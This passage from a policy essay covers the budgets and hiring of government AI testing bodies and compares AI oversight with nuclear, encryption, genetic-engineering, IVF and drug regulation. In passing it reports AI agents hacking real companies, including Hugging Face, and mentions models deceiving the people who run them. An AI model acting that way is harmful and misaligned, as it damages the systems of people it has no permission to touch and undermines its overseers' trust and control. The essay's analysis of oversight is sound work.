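An oversight body can also need much less money if it has the legal power to demand evidence. The FDA, for example, requires clinical trials that applicants pay for. AISI and the US AI centre lack that power, so they must do much of the testing themselves.

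NIST's $16 million increase would fund 34 posts, including AI researchers and two senior specialists in cyberattacks. Salaries and benefits would take about $5 million in the first year, when many posts would be empty for part of the year. Most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and running costs.

With the increase, the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year instead of five by 2029. The four extra reports in the first year work out at $4 million each, which overstates the cost of a report because the centre also does research and work it does not publish. Eight reports a year is barely more than one for each company that signed the accord, and several of those companies release more than one important model a year.

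Pay is another problem. The technical posts in the plan pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year, and frontier laboratories often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Kratsios told the House committee that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they can easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted experts to come for "tours of duty". That is realistic, but it makes oversight less independent, because somebody who expects to return to a laboratory in two years may not want to embarrass it.

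AISI's experience is more encouraging. It has more than 100 technical staff, while NIST's entire AI programme had 93 posts of all kinds in 2026. AISI has attracted people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government can compete for talent if it offers interesting work and enough money. It also has access to computing that does not come out of its £66 million budget. Using 2 percent of the £1.5 billion of public computers, for example, would be worth £30 million.

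Testing will probably also become more expensive. A chatbot can answer a list of dangerous questions in minutes, but an AI agent may need hours or days to attempt a realistic cyberattack, and testers have to repeat the attempt many times to get a reliable result. They also have to build secure networks for the agent to attack.

Evaluation is therefore cheap compared with building frontier models, but $10 million is too little for the work the United States has given its centre. NIST, Kratsios and Obernolte all wanted the centre to have more money, and they disagree mainly over whether it needs roughly three or ten times as much.

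## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, genetic engineering and fertility treatment to work out how governments should oversee it. None is a close match. Parts of oversight are harder for AI because software is much easier to copy than a reactor, and a chatbot has no single purpose that a regulator could test it for. Other differences matter less than people often think.

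### What other writers have concluded

Vermeer (2024) compared generative AI with four earlier technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. One was encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The table shows Vermeer's ratings. "Dual use" means having both civilian and military uses.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
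|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's advice depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, they could borrow from nuclear governance, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If it poses little risk, they could leave it mostly to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer prefers scientist-led rules, like those for genetic engineering, to government controls like the failed American attempt to restrict encryption.

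Frontier AI already fits both dangerous cases. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone can download a finished model such as DeepSeek's R1. Governments may therefore need nuclear-style controls while a company is building a model and a different approach after its release.

Scientist-led rules also have a poor recent record. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, violating Chinese regulations and ignoring other scientists' public warnings. Some researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. Vermeer's rating of genetic engineering as not dual use is also doubtful, because the rating deliberately leaves out biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty banning those weapons took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after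 the Asilomar conference.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked whether Asilomar resembled early AI safety work closely enough to be encouraging. In both cases the risks were new and complicated, and people could not safely learn from their mistakes. But eminent biologists led the effort in 1975, and they were worried about experiments they could do immediately. In 2015 few leading AI researchers were similarly involved, and those few expected the danger to be at least fifteen years away.

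Both differences have shrunk since Grace wrote. Prominent AI researchers signed the warnings of 2023, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Asilomar is therefore a closer comparison now, except that AI is a much larger and richer field. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because there were few researchers and less commercial pressure.

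Grace also doubts that Asilomar proves as much as its admirers think, because the feared organisms never appeared. If a dangerous germ would otherwise escape about once a month, precautions that halved the rate would halve the problem for a germ that caused brief stomach aches. For a germ that could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop work and agree on rules, but weak evidence that such rules could contain a catastrophe.

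Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, chose more hopeful examples in *AI Needs You* (2024), including the 1967 treaty on outer space and Britain's regulation of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The first IVF baby was born in 1978. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and doctors and research funders started a voluntary licensing body the next year. In 1990 Parliament created a statutory authority that licenses clinics and embryo research. No accident prompted this regulation, and it is an encouraging precedent for making AISI's voluntary testing a legal requirement, although 12 years would be a long time to wait.

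More critical accounts of Asilomar appeared on its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Hurlbut argued that self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made people distrust them. In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), Blue and Hogan had already used the history of biotechnology to criticise the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. They objected that the Asilomar model leaves the public and regulators to react to what experts have decided.

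A second summit at Asilomar in February 2025 led to 27 "entreaties" about biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In 1975, the scientists took on responsibility themselves in front of witnesses, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). The AI warnings of 2023 were more like the 2025 entreaties, because the companies whose leaders signed them mostly asked other people to act.

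### Who pays for the technology

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A difference often mentioned in these works is that private companies lead AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. The American government also paid for nearly all rockets in 1957 and for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

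Private funding removes an easy way to enforce rules. NIH could make university biologists follow rules by attaching conditions to their grants, but a company that raises billions from investors does not need a grant. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI refused to explain how it had trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*.

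Grace is more optimistic about companies and reports that genetics firms followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily and more rigorously than most universities did. This seems too generous, since at least one firm, Cetus, hoped that the city of Emeryville would not enforce its rules.

Like AI companies, drug makers were private, and Congress still gave the FDA power over them. Private ownership makes oversight harder for a government that relies on grants or persuasion, but for one willing to pass a law, it mostly changes how oversight works without making it harder. It can even help, because the government is not judging its own project, as NASA was with the space shuttle.

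### One model, many uses

Approval before sale is considerably harder for AI than for medicines. A drug company says what its product is for, and since 1962 it has had to prove that the product works for that purpose. But a chatbot may write poems, diagnose an illness and find flaws in a bank's software. Nobody can test every use, and it is hard to say whether the chatbot's overall benefits outweigh its risks.

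Recombinant DNA is a better guide because, like AI, it was a general technique. NIH graded the risk of each kind of experiment instead of judging the technique as a whole. AI testers can similarly look for particular abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, and ask for stronger safeguards when they find one.

Some of the works Hatz reviewed go further and propose copying "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation. A developer would have to show that certain risks were below limits set in advance. The regulator would not need a complete list of a model's uses, but it would need a reliable way to measure each risk. Engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but much less on how often a model will deceive the people who run it.

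### Copying and recall

Encryption shows how hard it is to control software. The US government had a near-monopoly on advanced civilian encryption until a practical method called RSA appeared in 1978, according to *Restricting dangerous research*. The government then restricted exports of strong encryption. Vermeer finds that this probably slowed its spread around the world, but that the determined users who worried the government most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The restrictions also encouraged companies to support deliberately weak, "export-grade" encryption, which caused security problems that researchers were still finding in 2023.

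Controls on nuclear weapons worked better. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. Governments had physical things to watch, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions.

The nearest equivalent to nuclear material in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. Hatz describes several proposals to control chips roughly as governments control nuclear material. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little about trained models that have already been released.

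Easy copying therefore makes oversight much harder for models that people can download, because no agency can get every copy back. But it can make oversight easier when a company keeps the model on its own computers, because the company can withdraw it from every customer at once. The FDA, by contrast, had to track down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide around the country. So the case for checking a model before release is much stronger when the company plans to let people download it.

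### The pace of change

AI models improve within months, while the drug bill of 1933 spent five years in Congress. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks. They say people find harmful uses of a new technology sooner than helpful ones because destroying is easier than building, and laws and customs then have to catch up.

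The historical cases only partly support this argument. CERT and NIH's recombinant DNA committee both formed within months of the alarms that prompted them. Governments were slow mainly when they had to create legal powers, as with CISA's reporting rule.

Once a body has those powers, it can keep up fairly well if its rules are easy to change, as NIH's were. The speed of AI development makes oversight harder, but the greatest difficulty is getting the powers in time. That speed is also a reason to write a broad right of access into the law and leave the details of testing to the agency.

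### Tracing the harm

Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks, and its maker's name was on the bottle. An AI system's mistakes can be much harder to notice. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. A doctor treating one patient could hardly have discovered this, because the pattern shows up only across many patients' records.

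Responsibility can also be unclear when one company trains a model, another builds a product with it and a customer misuses the product. Nuclear law offers a partial solution. It makes a plant's operator liable for an accident, often with compulsory insurance and a cap on total liability, as some of the works in Hatz's review discuss. Victims then do not have to work out which supplier was at fault. A similar rule for AI would help people who know that a model caused the damage but not whom to blame, though it would not help those who never learn that a model was involved.

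This difference makes oversight harder for harms spread thinly over many people. It matters less for a sudden incident such as the hacking of Hugging Face, where OpenAI could identify its own agents as the cause. But in such a case the developer holds most of the evidence, so investigators need access that does not depend on its consent.

### Do people choose the analogy that suits them?

All these comparisons warrant distrust because people can usually find a precedent for a policy they already want. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA, which would leave the companies free to build AI under supervision. Supporters of open AI models cite the openness that shaped the early internet. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* cites fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet as reasons to help society adapt to AI. That may be good advice,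 but following it would require less of OpenAI than an inspectorate would.

People have drawn several incompatible lessons from Asilomar alone. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes it as a touchstone, with people asking whether each powerful new technology is "another Asilomar moment". Watson came to see it as an overreaction, Krimsky thought that it kept the public out, and Scheffler finds that the local rules that followed it helped the industry. Citing Asilomar in an argument about AI therefore adds very little unless the writer explains which lesson they mean.

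Comparing many cases makes it harder to pick a convenient one. Deaths led to a strong regulator in the FDA's case, but the Apollo 1 fire led to a panel that could only advise, so someone who knew only the FDA's history might overestimate how often deaths lead to strong regulators. The choice of cases can still be biased. Vermeer picked technologies that differ from one another, but mainly ones that influential people were already citing.

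Hatz offers a different defence, that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one work in the review, this implies that a rival will probably also reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That lesson depends on how governments behave, so it can hold even if AI is very unlike nuclear technology.

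This defence is persuasive, but the review probably makes analogies look more useful than they are. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison but did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth, and those that made no recommendations. This presumably excluded some sceptics. The relevant comparison may also change faster than researchers can publish. Early papers compared AI with the discovery of nuclear fission, while more recent ones often look at treaties and the regulation of power plants.

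There is little direct evidence that studying history leads to better AI policy. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants used history to plan backwards from imagined futures. The researchers thought the method was promising, but recommended designing later workshops to test whether the history helped. Vermeer ends with a warning from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Until someone runs those tests, it is safer to use historical cases to show that a confident claim is wrong than to choose a policy.

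### Reform without waiting for a shock

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose work that governments could start without waiting for a disaster. They also announce a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and explain how their view differs from two more common ones.

Kapoor and colleagues believe that AI will be transformative, but that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do. They want to reform institutions while that slower change is under way. Many AI executives think instead that superintelligence will transform society almost regardless of laws and institutions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption, because they concentrate on slowing AI down. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and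 want technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps with more computer simulation, rather than conclude, as some people do, that AI will change little. They take seriously the complaint that the FDA delays useful drugs, but they would still require approval before sale.

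They also want "resilience", or society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend only on well-behaved models or on keeping models away from dangerous people. The failure of encryption controls and the usefulness of CERT both support this view.

CERT also shows the limits of resilience, because it helped the victims of flawed software but did not make anyone write better software. Kapoor and colleagues partly avoid this objection by calling for many kinds of defence together. Their claim that resilience is the most neglected kind is more doubtful, at least in Britain, where the government's October package gave more than twice as much to cyber defence and biosecurity as to AISI.

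A more serious objection is that there may be less time to respond. Slow adoption may give a hospital or a law firm years to adjust, but it does not slow an attack. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did not need the company to adopt them first. There would also be less time if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to keep testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written, but better models could soon change that.

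Reform is possible without a shock, as the IVF authority and the split of the Atomic Energy Commission show, but both followed years of argument. The proposals may still be useful even if legislators ignore them for now, because a draft could already exist when the next shock comes, as one did at the time of the elixir deaths in 1937.
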